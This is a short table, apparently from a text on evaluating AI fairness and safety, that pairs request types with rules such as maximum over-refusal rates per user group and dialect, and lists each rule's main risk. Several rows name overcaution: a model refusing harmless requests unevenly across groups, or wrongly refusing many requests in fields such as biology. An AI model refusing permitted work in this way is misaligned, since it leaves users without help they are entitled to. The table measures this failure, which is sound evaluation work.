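| Behavior | Suitable rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests from different user groups | A maximum over-refusal rate for every group, checked with paired prompts in several dialects | A lax maximum excuses a large gap |
| Hateful requests about different target groups | A maximum harmful compliance rate for every group, with a limit on refusing harmless requests about it | The system learns to react to group names |
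| Requests that could seriously harm other people | One risk threshold for all users, and a maximum miss rate for every dialect and phrasing | Many wrongful refusals in fields such as biology |
| Questions where a difference between groups matters | A minimum accuracy both where groups differ and where they don't | The model denies real differences or invents false ones |
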